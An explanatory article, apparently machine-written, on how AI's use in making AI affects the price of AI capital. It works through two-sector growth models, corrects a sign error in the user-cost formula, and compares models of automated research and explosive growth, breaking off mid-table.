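# AI as an input to its own production: feedback on research productivity and the cost of AI capital

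## How does productivity in making AI set the price of using it?

AI capital is the stock of software, trained models, data and computing equipment that delivers AI services. Hospitals, banks and law firms use it, and so do the companies that produce it. Engineers at AI laboratories, for example, write code for the next model with help from the current one. If AI makes its producers more productive, AI capital gets cheaper. Producers then have a reason to use more of it, which may raise their productivity again. The strength of this feedback matters because the price of AI capital affects how fast other industries adopt it and how income divides between workers and the owners of capital.

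*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop in terms of national accounts, the statistics governments use to compute output and investment. The paper is a preliminary draft written for a Stanford conference on AI and economic measurement, according to *Our AI work*, a page by Haskel (2026), one of the paper's four authors. The draft describes the feedback in words but leaves it out of the equations, which link productivity to the price of AI capital, and that price to the yearly cost of using the capital. One of these links has the wrong sign, which needs to be corrected before the feedback is added to the equations.

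### Makers and users

The framework splits the economy into two sectors, and the upstream one produces AI capital, from chips and data centres to trained models. Nvidia and AMD sell processors, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own. Bontadini and colleagues put revenue from AI chips at roughly $180 billion in 2025. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and CoreWeave install the processors in data centres and rent out computing time (about $27 billion of revenue attributable to AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others train models and sell access to them (about $20 billion). Smaller businesses sell the tooling around models, and others build finished applications such as coding assistants. Bontadini and colleagues offer these figures as orders of magnitude. Chips account for most of the revenue and, in their account, are also the main influence on what AI capital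 costs.

The downstream sector is the rest of the economy, which uses AI capital to make other things. The sectors are divided by activity, so a single company can have parts in both. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) use the same division in an earlier paper, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They count a firm's in-house production of software and other commercial knowledge as upstream even when the firm's main business is something else. On this view, a bank's team that builds a fraud-detection model is upstream, while the branch that uses the model is downstream.

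Each sector turns inputs into output:

AI capital produced = A × F(AI capital, other capital, labour)

everything else produced = B × G(AI capital, other capital, labour, organisational capital)

F and G describe how inputs combine. Organisational capital means the redesigned processes, retrained staff and similar investments that a firm needs before AI is of much use to it. This need is one reason why a fall in price need not lead to quick adoption. AI capital appears on the right-hand side of both equations, so AI can replace labour in the wider economy and, separately, in making AI.

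A and B are total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. If a laboratory doubles its staff, chips and buildings and gets twice the output, its total factor productivity has not changed. If it gets 10 per cent more output from the same inputs, its total factor productivity has risen by 10 per cent. The distinction from output per worker matters for AI because a laboratory that buys its engineers more computing will raise output per engineer but not necessarily A, since the additional computing is also an input and costs money.

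Economists use two-sector models because a one-sector model misses the main gain. Oulton (2012), in *Long term implications of the ICT revolution*, argued this for information and communication technology (ICT), whose prices had been falling very fast for decades. In his model, most of the boost to growth comes from using the technology, and a country that produces none of it still benefits because its exports buy more and more computing. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Services and their Prices*, extended the model to cloud services and applied it to the United States. The ICT-producing sector was only about 6 per cent of GDP, yet they calculated that ICT would add 1.4 percentage points a year to long-run growth in output per hour, about a quarter of it through purchases of cloud and related services.

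### From productivity to price

The link between productivity and price takes three lines. Suppose both sectors buy the same mix of inputs at the same prices, and call the cost of one standard bundle of inputs c. An upstream firm gets A units of AI capital from a bundle, so a unit costs c/A. A downstream firm gets B units of its own product, so a unit of that costs c/B. Competition pushes prices down to cost, and the price of AI capital relative to other things is therefore

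P = (c/A) ÷ (c/B) = B/A

The cost of inputs has dropped out. Wages may rise or electricity may become dear, but both sectors pay, and the ratio stays put. P can only move if A and B grow at different rates. Writing π for the yearly rate at which P falls,

π = growth of A − growth of B

If total factor productivity grows by 20 per cent a year upstream and 1 per cent downstream, the relative price of AI capital falls by 19 per cent a year. This is Oulton's result, which Bontadini and colleagues apply to AI.

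The relation can also be used in reverse, to infer productivity from prices. A can't be observed directly, but prices can, and the rate at which they fall can be used to estimate how much faster productivity is growing upstream than elsewhere. The estimate is only as good as the price index. Byrne and Corrado found that prices of ICT investment goods fell by 8.0 per cent a year from 2004 to 2015 once the index properly accounted for improving quality, while official American data showed a fall of 2.1 per cent. Applying the relation to the official figures would have understated the sector's productivity growth by almost six percentage points a year.

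The relation depends on three assumptions, which Byrne and Corrado state: competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling the inputs doubles the output), and production functions that are identical across the two sectors apart from A and B. They describe the last as a major simplification. It looks doubtful for AI, since the upstream sector presumably spends a much larger share of its budget on AI capital than a typical hospital does. Bontadini and colleagues write different production functions for the two sectors, then use the relation as a long-run approximation.

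One can work out what the difference does. If AI capital has a larger share of costs upstream than downstream, the relation gains a term:

π = growth of A − growth of B + (upstream share − downstream share) × (rate at which AI capital gets cheaper relative to other inputs)

If, for illustration, AI capital accounts for 30 per cent of upstream costs and 5 per cent of downstream costs, and the cost of using it falls in step with its purchase price, the earlier productivity figures give a price decline of about 26 per cent a year instead of 19. AI capital is an input to its own production, so each fall in its price lowers the cost of making the next unit. This is a kind of feedback, and it requires no change in productivity growth. The rate of decline is constant while the shares stay fixed, and increases if AI's share of upstream costs rises.

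Changes in profit margins also affect the price of AI capital. A constant margin doesn't change π, because it raises the price by the same proportion every year. But a shrinking margin makes AI capital cheaper even without a gain in productivity, and a widening one can hide a gain. Because one company sells most of the chips, price changes over two or three years may be a poor measure of productivity growth.

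### From purchase price to rent

Most downstream firms pay for access to AI rather than buying a data centre or a trained model. They therefore care about the rental price, which is the cost of using one unit of AI capital for a year. Economists also call this the user cost. A firm that owns its equipment bears the same cost without receiving a bill.

The standard derivation starts from somebody who buys a unit of capital and rents it out. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* gives the owner's net profit as the income from renting, minus the loss from depreciation, plus any capital gain from a change in the price of capital. Let R be the rent, and δ the share of the unit's value that ageing and wear remove each year. When capital is getting cheaper at rate π, the capital gain is a loss of πP. Under competition the owner's net profit just matches the real return ϱ that the same money would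 earn elsewhere:

R − δP − πP = ϱP

and so

R = P(ϱ + δ + π)

The rent has to cover the return on the money, the ageing of the machine, and the fall in the machine's resale value as new equipment of the same quality gets cheaper. The third item is obsolescence. (Depreciation rates in company accounts often lump it together with wear. Anyone who puts such a rate in for δ and then adds π counts the same loss twice.)

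Bontadini and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before π, but their own footnote shows that it should be a plus. The footnote starts from the nominal version of the user cost, P × (nominal interest rate + δ − growth in the price of AI capital), and replaces the nominal interest rate with ϱ plus downstream inflation. The bracket then becomes ϱ + δ + downstream inflation − growth in the price of AI capital. They define π as downstream inflation minus growth in the price of AI capital, so the bracket equals ϱ + δ + π.

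Byrne and Corrado provide a check from outside the draft, though Corrado is an author of both papers. They subtract the rate of price change, which is negative for ICT, so the term adds to the rent. The formula needs a minus sign only when the symbol after it stands for a price increase. In the 2026 draft the symbol stands for a decrease, and the minus sign was probably carried over from the older convention.

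Numbers make the error plain. Take a unit of AI capital that costs $100, a real return of 7 per cent and depreciation of 30 per cent. For π use 0.487, the trend rate of decline in the authors' own capability-adjusted price index for AI models. (That is a continuously compounded rate, equal to a fall of 38.5 per cent over a year. It leaves out general inflation, which would make π slightly larger.)

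- With the plus sign, the rent is 100 × (0.07 + 0.30 + 0.487) = $85.70 a year.
- With the minus sign, it is 100 × (0.07 + 0.30 − 0.487) = −$11.70 a year.

The printed version implies a negative user cost, meaning the owner would pay customers to take the equipment. User costs can be negative in real data when an asset such as land appreciates fast enough to outweigh the cost of holding it. AI capital is losing value, so appreciation cannot explain a negative user cost here.

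Following the owner through one year gives the same direction. After twelve months 0.7 of the unit remains, a whole unit now sells for $61.45, and the holding is worth $43. To end the year with $107, the owner needs $64 in rent. Had prices stood still, $37 would have been enough. ($64 is less than $85.70 because the formula gives a rate at the opening price for a whole unit, and both the price and the unit shrink as the year goes on.)

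The sign error does not affect the draft's price index, which uses the posted prices of AI models rather than the rental formula. It does affect the claim that rents and purchase prices fall at the same rate as long as ϱ and δ are constant. With the correct sign, π must also be constant for R to be a fixed multiple of P. The multiple grows when the price decline speeds up, so rents then fall more slowly than purchase prices.

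Suppose π climbs evenly from 0.30 to 0.50 over two years, with ϱ and δ as before. The purchase price drops by about 55 per cent, but the bracket in the rental formula grows from 0.67 to 0.87, so the rent drops by only about 42 per cent. A sudden jump in π would push rents up for a while, because owners who expect their equipment to lose value faster charge more for it today. Owners set the rent on a forecast of π, and lose money if prices fall faster than forecast. If upstream productivity growth sped up, the prices users pay would therefore fall later and by less than the purchase price.

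Rents can also diverge from purchase prices when providers change how fully they use their servers. Byrne and Corrado point out that a cloud provider that keeps its servers busier needs less hardware for each unit of service. If the provider passes the saving on to users rather than keeping it, the price of the service falls faster than the price of the servers, at least until there is no more idle capacity to fill.

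### What "accelerates" can mean

In their draft, Bontadini and colleagues describe a self-amplifying process in which using AI capital upstream raises productivity there (A), higher A lowers the price of AI capital (P), and lower P leads the upstream sector to accumulate more AI capital. But their equations include AI capital only as an input to F and treat A as given, which they acknowledge in their conclusion is a simplification. They add that if past use of AI did affect present research productivity, the price of AI capital would depend on the whole history of upstream investment. Their 2025 paper also lacks an equation for A. In it, they attribute growth in total factor productivity to knowledge that spills over free of charge, such as open-source software, and acknowledge that the model is not very specific about what drives that growth.

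Whatever that equation is, "AI accelerates the fall in its own cost" can mean three different things. The table starts from a price of 100 that would otherwise fall by 20 per cent a year.

| Price of AI capital after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback: falls 20% every year | 80 | 64 | 51 | 33 | 11 |
| One-time gain: an additional 25% off in year 1, then 20% a year | 60 | 48 | 38 | 25 | 8 |
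| Faster steady decline: falls 30% every year | 70 | 49 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| Rising rate: falls 20%, then 25%, then 30%, and so on | 80 | 60 | 42 | 16 | 0.3 |

If laboratories adopted a coding assistant, cut their costs by a quarter, and then kept improving at the old pace, one would expect a one-time gain. Prices would stay permanently lower than they would have been without the assistant, by a constant percentage. For prices to fall at a faster steady rate, A must grow permanently faster, with AI continuing to add to the pace of improvement each year. For the rate of decline to keep rising, each round of improvement must make the next one larger or quicker.

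After two years, the one-time gain and the faster steady decline give almost the same price, 48 and 49. After three years, all the paths with feedback lie between 34 and 42, and a few unusually expensive or cheap products could easily hide differences that small. The draft's price index covers three years.

Companies have been putting more money and people into AI, and growth in those outside inputs can speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to its own production. A rising rate of improvement would therefore not show that AI does contribute, either. The strong claim is that the rate would keep rising even if funding and staffing stopped growing. Economists can test that claim only after specifying how A depends on the AI that the upstream sector has already used.

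## What changes when past use of AI raises the productivity of making AI?

The missing equation has to link upstream productivity, A, to the AI that the upstream sector bought in earlier years. Nobody knows its exact form, so the model below is an illustration. It combines standard parts of growth economics, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates. The model can show when feedback only makes AI capital cheaper than it would have been, and when it makes the price fall faster and faster.

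The feedback through production costs described earlier needs separating out first, because in price data it can look like feedback on research.

### The static multiplier

Suppose that AI capital makes up a share α of the cost of making AI capital, and that labour makes up the rest. The cost of one unit is then proportional to

(price of AI capital)^α × wage^(1−α) ÷ A

Competition brings the price down to this cost, so the price depends partly on itself. Write p for the price of AI capital relative to wages. Leaving out a constant, p = p^α ÷ A, and so

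p = A^(−1/(1−α))

(This assumes that rents move in proportion to purchase prices, which they do when π is constant.)

Doubling A halves the relative price if α is zero, divides it by 2.7 if α is 0.3, and divides it by 4 if α is 0.5. The price falls more when α is higher because each fall in the price of AI capital makes it cheaper to produce more. For example, when α is 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in productivity first makes AI capital 1 per cent cheaper. That takes 0.3 per cent off the cost of making more of it, which takes off another 0.09 per cent, and so on. These reductions add up to 1/(1−0.3), or about 1.43 per cent.

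The same multiplier applies to anything that firms use to make other things. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, gives the example of electricity. Inefficient power stations raise costs for banks and builders. This makes new dams harder to finance and build, which further holds back electricity generation. Intermediate goods such as electricity account for about half of gross output. In his model, doubling productivity multiplies output by 2.8 when capital is the only produced input, and by 8 when intermediate goods are included.

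Even a small share can matter a lot. A well-known estimate is that technical progress in equipment accounts for about 60 per cent of post-war American growth. Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Mapping Prices into Productivity in Multisector Growth Models*, recalculated this with equipment supplying 10 per cent of the intermediate goods that every sector uses, and the figure rose to 93 per cent.

Prices also provide some evidence of the effect. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) derives the prediction that prices fall faster in industries with longer production chains behind them, and finds this pattern across industries. But the pattern covers inputs of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an industry using its own output.

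By contrast, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) assumes that labour alone makes AI. In the notation used here, α is zero, and the model has no multiplier of this sort.

The static multiplier does not change the growth of A, and it is finite however large α is, because α is a share of cost and cannot exceed one.

### Adding research

To make A grow faster, the model needs research. Let L be the number of people doing research in the upstream sector, and X the sector's yearly outlay on AI for research, in units of constant purchasing power. To keep the static multiplier out of the way, set α to zero and hold wages and downstream productivity constant. The price of AI capital is then proportional to 1/A, and an outlay of X buys an amount of AI proportional to X × A. People and AI combine into research effort:

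effort = L^(1−s) × (X × A)^s

The exponent s is the AI share of research, so 1 per cent more AI raises research effort by s per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why s could in principle be estimated from laboratories' accounts. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, s equals the share of the research budget spent on AI. If they choose badly, the budget share still reflects what they believe an extra unit of AI is worth to them.

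Effort raises productivity through an equation that growth economists have used since the 1990s:

growth rate of A = θ × effort^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much doing more research at the same time raises that pace. It is below one if doubling effort less than doubles the pace, for instance because two teams pursue the same idea. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

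The return to research, η, is λ divided by β. If effort grows by 1 per cent a year, this raises the growth rate of A by λ per cent each year, while rising difficulty lowers it by β times the growth of A. These effects balance when A grows by λ/β per cent a year.

The loop gain is G = s × η (unrelated to the downstream production function, also called G). A 1 per cent rise in A makes AI 1 per cent cheaper, so the same outlay buys 1 per cent more of it. That raises effort by s per cent, which in the long run raises A by a further s × η per cent. With s = 1/3 and η = 1.5, the first 1 per cent leads to another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent.

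This resembles the static multiplier, with G in place of α, except that η and G can both exceed one. When G exceeds one, each round is larger than the one before and the series has no finite sum.

G also cannot exceed η in this model, because the AI share of research cannot exceed one. If η is below one, even fully automated research stays below the threshold. Automating research completely isn't sufficient for an intelligence explosion if improvements get harder to find quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set one off.

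Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration reduces to G > 1 in this model, and their rough calibration puts AI below that level so far. More complex models have the same kind of threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds several fields of research and feedback through the wider economy, and growth becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

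### Below, at and above a loop gain of one

Putting the expression for effort into the research equation gives

growth rate of A = θ × L^((1−s)λ) × X^(sλ) × A^(−b)

with b = β − sλ, which is the same as β × (1 − G). A higher A makes further improvement harder, with strength β, and makes AI for research cheaper, with strength sλ. The exponent b is what remains of the difficulty after the cheaper AI has offset part of it.

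Suppose the number of researchers and spending on AI stay constant. Let λ = 1 and β = 2/3, so that η = 1.5, and suppose the price of AI capital initially falls at 20 per cent a year.

With G = 0.5 (AI has a third of the research budget), b is positive and progress slows. After ten years the price is falling by 12 per cent a year, and after twenty by 9 per cent. It never stops falling, but sustaining a 20 per cent annual decline would take ever more people and money.

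When G = 1, b is zero. Cheaper AI exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and the price falls at 20 per cent a year for as long as the inputs stay constant.

With G = 1.2 (AI has 80 per cent of the budget), b is negative and the acceleration is self-sustaining. The rate of decline rises to 27 per cent after ten years and 42 per cent after twenty, without any additional people or money.

If the exponents never changed, the price in the last case would reach zero after about 34 years. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives this behaviour for a whole economy. Growth becomes infinite in finite time when doubling the inputs that people can accumulate more than doubles output (increasing returns). Infinite productivity is impossible, so the result suggests that one of the constants has to change before year 34.

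### How much faster is the steady decline?

When the number of researchers and the outlay on AI grow steadily instead of staying fixed, and G is below one, the price settles into a steady rate of decline:

π = η × (growth of outside inputs) ÷ (1 − G)

The growth of outside inputs is an average of the growth in people and in outlay, with weights 1 − s and s. If researchers had to buy AI at a constant price, the rate would be η × (growth of outside inputs). The feedback multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − G).

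The full effect takes time to appear. Suppose people and outlay both grow at 6.7 per cent a year. If the price of AI for research is constant and η = 1.5, the price of AI capital elsewhere falls at 10 per cent a year. In year 0, researchers start paying this falling market price instead of the constant one.

| Loop gain G | Multiplier 1/(1 − G) | Rate of decline in year 0 | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
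|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 10% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10% | 12.9% | 16.4% | 50% |

(The rates are continuously compounded. A rate of 50 per cent means that the price falls by about 39 per cent over a year.)

The multiplier is very sensitive to G when G is close to one. If G were estimated at 0.8 but was really 0.9, the multiplier would be 10 instead of 5. Yet over the first five years, a fourfold difference in G changes the rate of decline by little more than two percentage points.

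The rate of decline also rises for years in every row, even though G is below one. This accelerating decline could not sustain itself, because the rate would start to fall if people and outlay stopped growing in year 10. Somebody with ten years of good price data would see the acceleration but might not realize that it depends on that growth.

A permanent rise in the level of spending, as opposed to its growth, has a smaller effect. If laboratories double X for good while G is 0.5, A eventually becomes twice as high as it would have been, and the price half as high, but the rate of decline returns to where it was. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reports the same division in a related growth model. Population growth determines the long-run growth rate, whereas saving and the share of resources in research mostly determine levels. (In that model the innovation process can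 also become unstable, so an economy won't always settle onto its steady path.)

One equation can therefore produce all three price paths from the earlier discussion of acceleration. When the loop gain G is below one, a jump in spending produces a one-time gain, and growing spending makes the price fall at a faster but steady rate. The rate of decline can keep rising on fixed inputs only if G is above one.

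### How today's price depends on past investment

The research equation also shows exactly how history enters the price. Multiply both sides by A^b, and the right-hand side contains only people and outlay. Adding these up from a starting date, 0, to the present, t, gives

A(t)^b = A(0)^b + b × θ × ∫ L^((1−s)λ) × X^(sλ) dt

(When G = 1, b is zero and the logarithm of A takes the place of A^b: log A(t) = log A(0) + θ × the same integral.)

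The integral is a running total of past research inputs. Since the price of AI capital is proportional to 1/A, today's price depends on that total and on where A started. Two upstream sectors with the same staff and budget today will charge different prices if one did more research in the past. For a given total, the timing of the research doesn't affect today's price.

This dependence on history does not require the use of AI in research, although Bontadini and colleagues connect the two. If researchers bought AI at a constant price, the same integral would still determine A, with β in place of b. Even in a sector whose researchers used no AI, prices would depend on past research. The AI feedback makes b smaller than β, and this determines how long the effects of past investment last.

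To see the difference, suppose that all upstream research stops for a year and then resumes with the same people and spending as before. Factories and data centres keep running during the halt, at unchanged productivity. As in the earlier example, η is 1.5, outside inputs are constant, and the price of AI capital is falling at 20 per cent a year when research stops.

With constant inputs, the halt delays all later progress by a year, so the price gap at any later date equals one year's worth of progress at that date. The table shows the percentage by which AI capital is more expensive than it would have been without the halt.

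| Years since research resumed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0.5 | 24% | 22% | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| G = 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G = 1.2 | 25% | 26% | 27% | 31% | 38% |

Below one, the gap fades. The sector that stopped has a lower A, so it has easier improvements left to find, and this outweighs the higher cost of its AI. At one, the two effects cancel and the gap persists. Above one, the higher cost outweighs the easier improvements and the gap widens, even though the halt ended long ago and both paths use the same people and money.

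Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the threshold in terms of small disturbances like this one. He uses a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of people each patient infects. His number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, and it equals G in the model here. Disturbances die away when it is below one and grow when it is above one.

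He also points out that more computing or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the loop gain. In the equations above, X and θ affect how fast A grows but do not appear in G. A well-funded sector with a loop gain of 0.3 could cut prices very quickly, while a poorly funded one with a loop gain of 1.1 might look unremarkable for some years.

A real halt would be harder to interpret than the table suggests, because funding would probably change too. Suppose G is again 0.5, but outside inputs grow by 7.4 per cent a year, just enough to keep the price falling at 20 per cent. If laboratories resume at the scale they would have reached without the halt, the gap shrinks from 25 per cent to 11 per cent after ten years. If they resume at the old scale and their budgets stay a year behind schedule, the gap stays at 25 per cent permanently. A lasting gap therefore wouldn't show that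 the loop gain is one unless we also knew what had happened to budgets.

### What the constant exponents assume

All of these results assume that s, λ and β are constant. This makes the equations easy to solve, but it is a strong assumption about an industry whose product may become tens or hundreds of times cheaper.

A constant s means that AI takes the same share of the research budget however cheap it gets. This is true only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, σ, is exactly one, as the basic model assumes. Suppose that AI starts with half of the budget and then becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, which takes about ten years if its relative price falls by 20 per cent a year. If σ is 1.5, laboratories shift towards AI so strongly that its share rises to 76 per cent. If σ is 0.5, its share drops to 24 per cent, because laboratories now have plenty of AI and spend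 most of their money on whatever it can't do. With η = 1.5, the loop gain starts at 0.75 in both cases. The fall in price raises it past the threshold to 1.14 if σ is 1.5, but lowers it to 0.36 if σ is 0.5.

The bottleneck could be people, but Cunningham and colleagues also include computing for experiments, computing to run AI researchers, and data. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can test only a few hundred ideas a week, another million will add little.

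A constant λ means that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much research is already going on. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and many AI researchers help only if they can divide up the work and combine what they find. His example is that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

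Trammell therefore limits useful effort by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for coordinating them. If coordination improves as quickly as inputs grow, the standard results survive. If it improves more slowly than inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If it improves more slowly still, automating research might raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. On his account, a loop gain above one is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. (He also notes that software researchers can share code and start with identical knowledge, so automation itself may bring a large one-time improvement in coordination.)

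The assumption that β is constant is also questionable, since a given line of research may run out. Burtsev models a frontier where improvement becomes much harder as capability approaches a limit. The loop gain can then be above one for a while and fall below it again, unless a new approach moves the limit. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and give a simple example. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would fall by only half. The loop could be strong at the start and very weak by the end, even if AI improved that process as much as possible.

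The model also assumes that an improvement makes research cheaper at once, whereas a laboratory must first train, test and release the improved system. In Burtsev's formulas, with G = 1.2 and the other numbers as before, the price gap after a halt at first widens by about 3 per cent of its size each year with no delay, and by about 2.5 per cent with a one-year delay. The delay doesn't move the threshold, but it limits how fast such a gap can grow once the threshold is passed. With a one-year delay, the limit is about 18 per cent a year (continuously compounded), however much is spent.

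Three other simplifications probably make the loop look weaker than it is. The first is setting α to zero. If AI capital is an input to production as well as to research, each 1 per cent gain in A lowers the price of AI by more than 1 per cent, and the loop gain becomes G/(1 − α). With α = 0.3, a G of just over 0.7 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This result assumes that competition passes savings on to buyers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist keeps the price of AI above the competitive level and slows its adoption. But a laboratory that does research with its own models can use them at cost, so a high price for customers need not weaken the loop much.

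Treating the outlay X as an outside input also leaves out the effect of better AI on X. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, and companies spend part of that money on more AI for research. If a 1 per cent rise in A leads laboratories to raise X by half a per cent, the loop gain is 1.5 times as large, and a G of 0.7 becomes 1.05. Cunningham and colleagues think that loops of this kind already operate within AI companies, though they expect the larger ones that run through the whole economy to be slower. Acceleration that depends on growing revenue would not count as self-sustaining on the strict definition, which holds money fixed. The distinction may not matter much to buyers of AI services, because the price falls faster either way.

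Finally, the model treats the upstream sector as a single laboratory. Real laboratories learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and buy each other's models. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even if each is below it on its own. For example, if each of two identical laboratories has a loop gain of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, the pair has a loop gain of 1.1. An estimate that used only one company's internal records would miss the 0.4.

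## What do models of automated research predict?

The minimal model holds the AI share of research, s, constant. Most published models start instead with a list of tasks and an assumption about which of them machines can do. They use much the same equation for how research raises productivity, but their forecasts differ widely. Income per person is 13 per cent above its old trend by 2060 in one model, while output becomes infinite within six years in another. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the tasks left to people.

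### Research as a list of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat research as a collection of tasks, such as ordering supplies, sequencing genomes and solving equations. People do each task until machines can. "Machines" here means all capital, which firms buy out of the economy's output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

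Suppose machines take over a batch of research tasks and automation then stops. As machines accumulate, the work they do becomes plentiful, and the tasks left to people limit total research output. Researchers have fewer tasks to cover, so they get more done, but this gain comes only once. Long-run growth then depends again on how fast the number of researchers grows.

If automation continues, growth can stay higher. Let q be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the notation used so far, with λ equal to one, the result in Aghion and colleagues is

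growth of A = η × (growth in the number of researchers + q/(1 − σ))

The last term combines two effects. The same researchers cover fewer tasks over time, so the number of people per task grows at rate q. A shortage of people can also slow the rest of the research on fewer tasks, which adds another q × σ/(1 − σ). If machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, σ is 0.5 and η is 1.5, then A grows by 15 per cent a year with no additional researchers. At that rate of automation, people still do about 8 per cent of the tasks after fifty years.

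Growth is steady here because the feedback has died out. Machines accumulate faster than automation extends the range of tasks they can do, so s shrinks towards zero and the loop gain shrinks with it. A keeps growing because machines keep taking over tasks, at a pace the model takes as given.

When machines can do every research task, no human task is left to hold up the others, and s equals one. Better technology then raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research, which improves technology further. A reaches infinity at a finite date if η is above one, but not if η is below one. The minimal model has the same threshold when s is one, although its feedback runs through cheaper AI rather than higher output.

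Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from a milder kind of explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. Full automation of ordinary production would cause the milder kind if technology kept improving at a steady rate.

Partial automation can also be enough for infinite growth if σ is one or higher. With σ above one, research can do without people, and under fairly general conditions the accumulation of machines causes an explosion even if automation goes no further. With σ equal to one, growth explodes if

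s × η × (effect of technology on output) ÷ (1 − automated share of production) > 1

The division at the end represents reinvestment, since additional output pays for additional machines, which produce more output. Suppose machines do half of the tasks in research and half in production, and η is 2. Growth then explodes if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. (The last step of the printed proof was wrong. Jones's corrected copy credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, so the result stands.)

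Aghion and colleagues themselves list several reasons to doubt the explosive cases. One is that improvements may get harder to find. They note that AI might remove this difficulty if it arises because people need ever longer to learn what is already known, but if it arises because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI will also have only the harder ones left to make.

Another reason is that physical limits constrain some technologies more than others. Computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. Economic growth has not accelerated despite the gains in computing. This counts against forecasts of an explosion of output, but it counts less against the claim that the price of AI capital will fall faster, because computing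 did become enormously cheaper.

Their remaining doubt is about incentives. Suppose each innovation requires a step that machines can do, then one that only people can do, and makes the previous innovation obsolete. If machines complete their step faster, a rival's innovation displaces the last one sooner, so people earn less from doing their step. In the extreme case, the return to human research falls to zero and innovation tapers off. This argument gets little attention in the later models, which mostly fix the share of resources that goes into research.

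### Several loops at once

Some people in the upstream industries improve chips and others improve algorithms, so a single research sector represents these industries only crudely. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the model, builds up the mathematics step by step. In that version, AI is software quality multiplied by the number of chips and the quality of each chip, so improving either software or chips makes the other more useful.

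This example has two sectors, software research and research on chip quality, and holds people and money fixed. In the 2025 calibration, the return to research is about 1.3 for most software and 5 for hardware. We assume, for illustration, that AI does half of software research and a tenth of hardware research, and that λ is one in both. The table shows how much a 1 per cent improvement in each technology increases the amount researchers add each year to that technology and to the other.

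| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to software quality | +0.73% | +0.50% |
| Yearly addition to chip quality | +0.10% | +0.90% |

Every number in the table is below one, so neither technology can speed up its own growth alone. If software improves by 1 per cent, for example, the yearly additions to it rise by only 0.73 per cent. But if chips also improve by 0.65 per cent at the same time, the yearly additions to software rise by 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.65, or about 1.05 per cent, and the additions to chips rise by about 0.68 per cent. Each of these increases is about 1.05 times the percentage improvement in the technology itself, so both growth rates go up.

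The factor 1.05 is the largest eigenvalue of the table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a system multiplies a combination of changes while keeping their proportions the same. Davidson and colleagues show that the system grows to infinity in finite time if an eigenvalue is above one.

Adding the loop gains leads to the same conclusion with less calculation. Software contributes 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 and hardware 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, for a total of 1.15. (The total isn't equal to the eigenvalue, but the two are always on the same side of one.) Each contribution is below one, so an analyst who looked only at software or only at hardware would conclude that the feedback fades.

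These technological loops run from one kind of research to another. The model also has an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and part of that output pays for more research. Without AI, this loop is very weak. In the 2025 calibration of a conventional growth model, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output and the capital stock by about 1.7 per cent. But capital has only a small role in research, and new ideas are hard to find, so the extra capital improves technology by about another 0.05 per cent.

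AI strengthens the economic loop because chips are capital that can do the work of researchers. Money can buy more chips, but it can't quickly produce more trained people. AI can also replace labour in ordinary production, which raises the output that pays for the next round of chips. With both kinds of loop included, an explosion still requires a sum to exceed one. The next table applies the 2025 calibration to the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate in the 2026 paper, with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation everywhere else.

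| Work that AI takes over | Automated share | Contribution at full automation | Contribution here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 0.83 to 1.3 | 0.83 to 1.3 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
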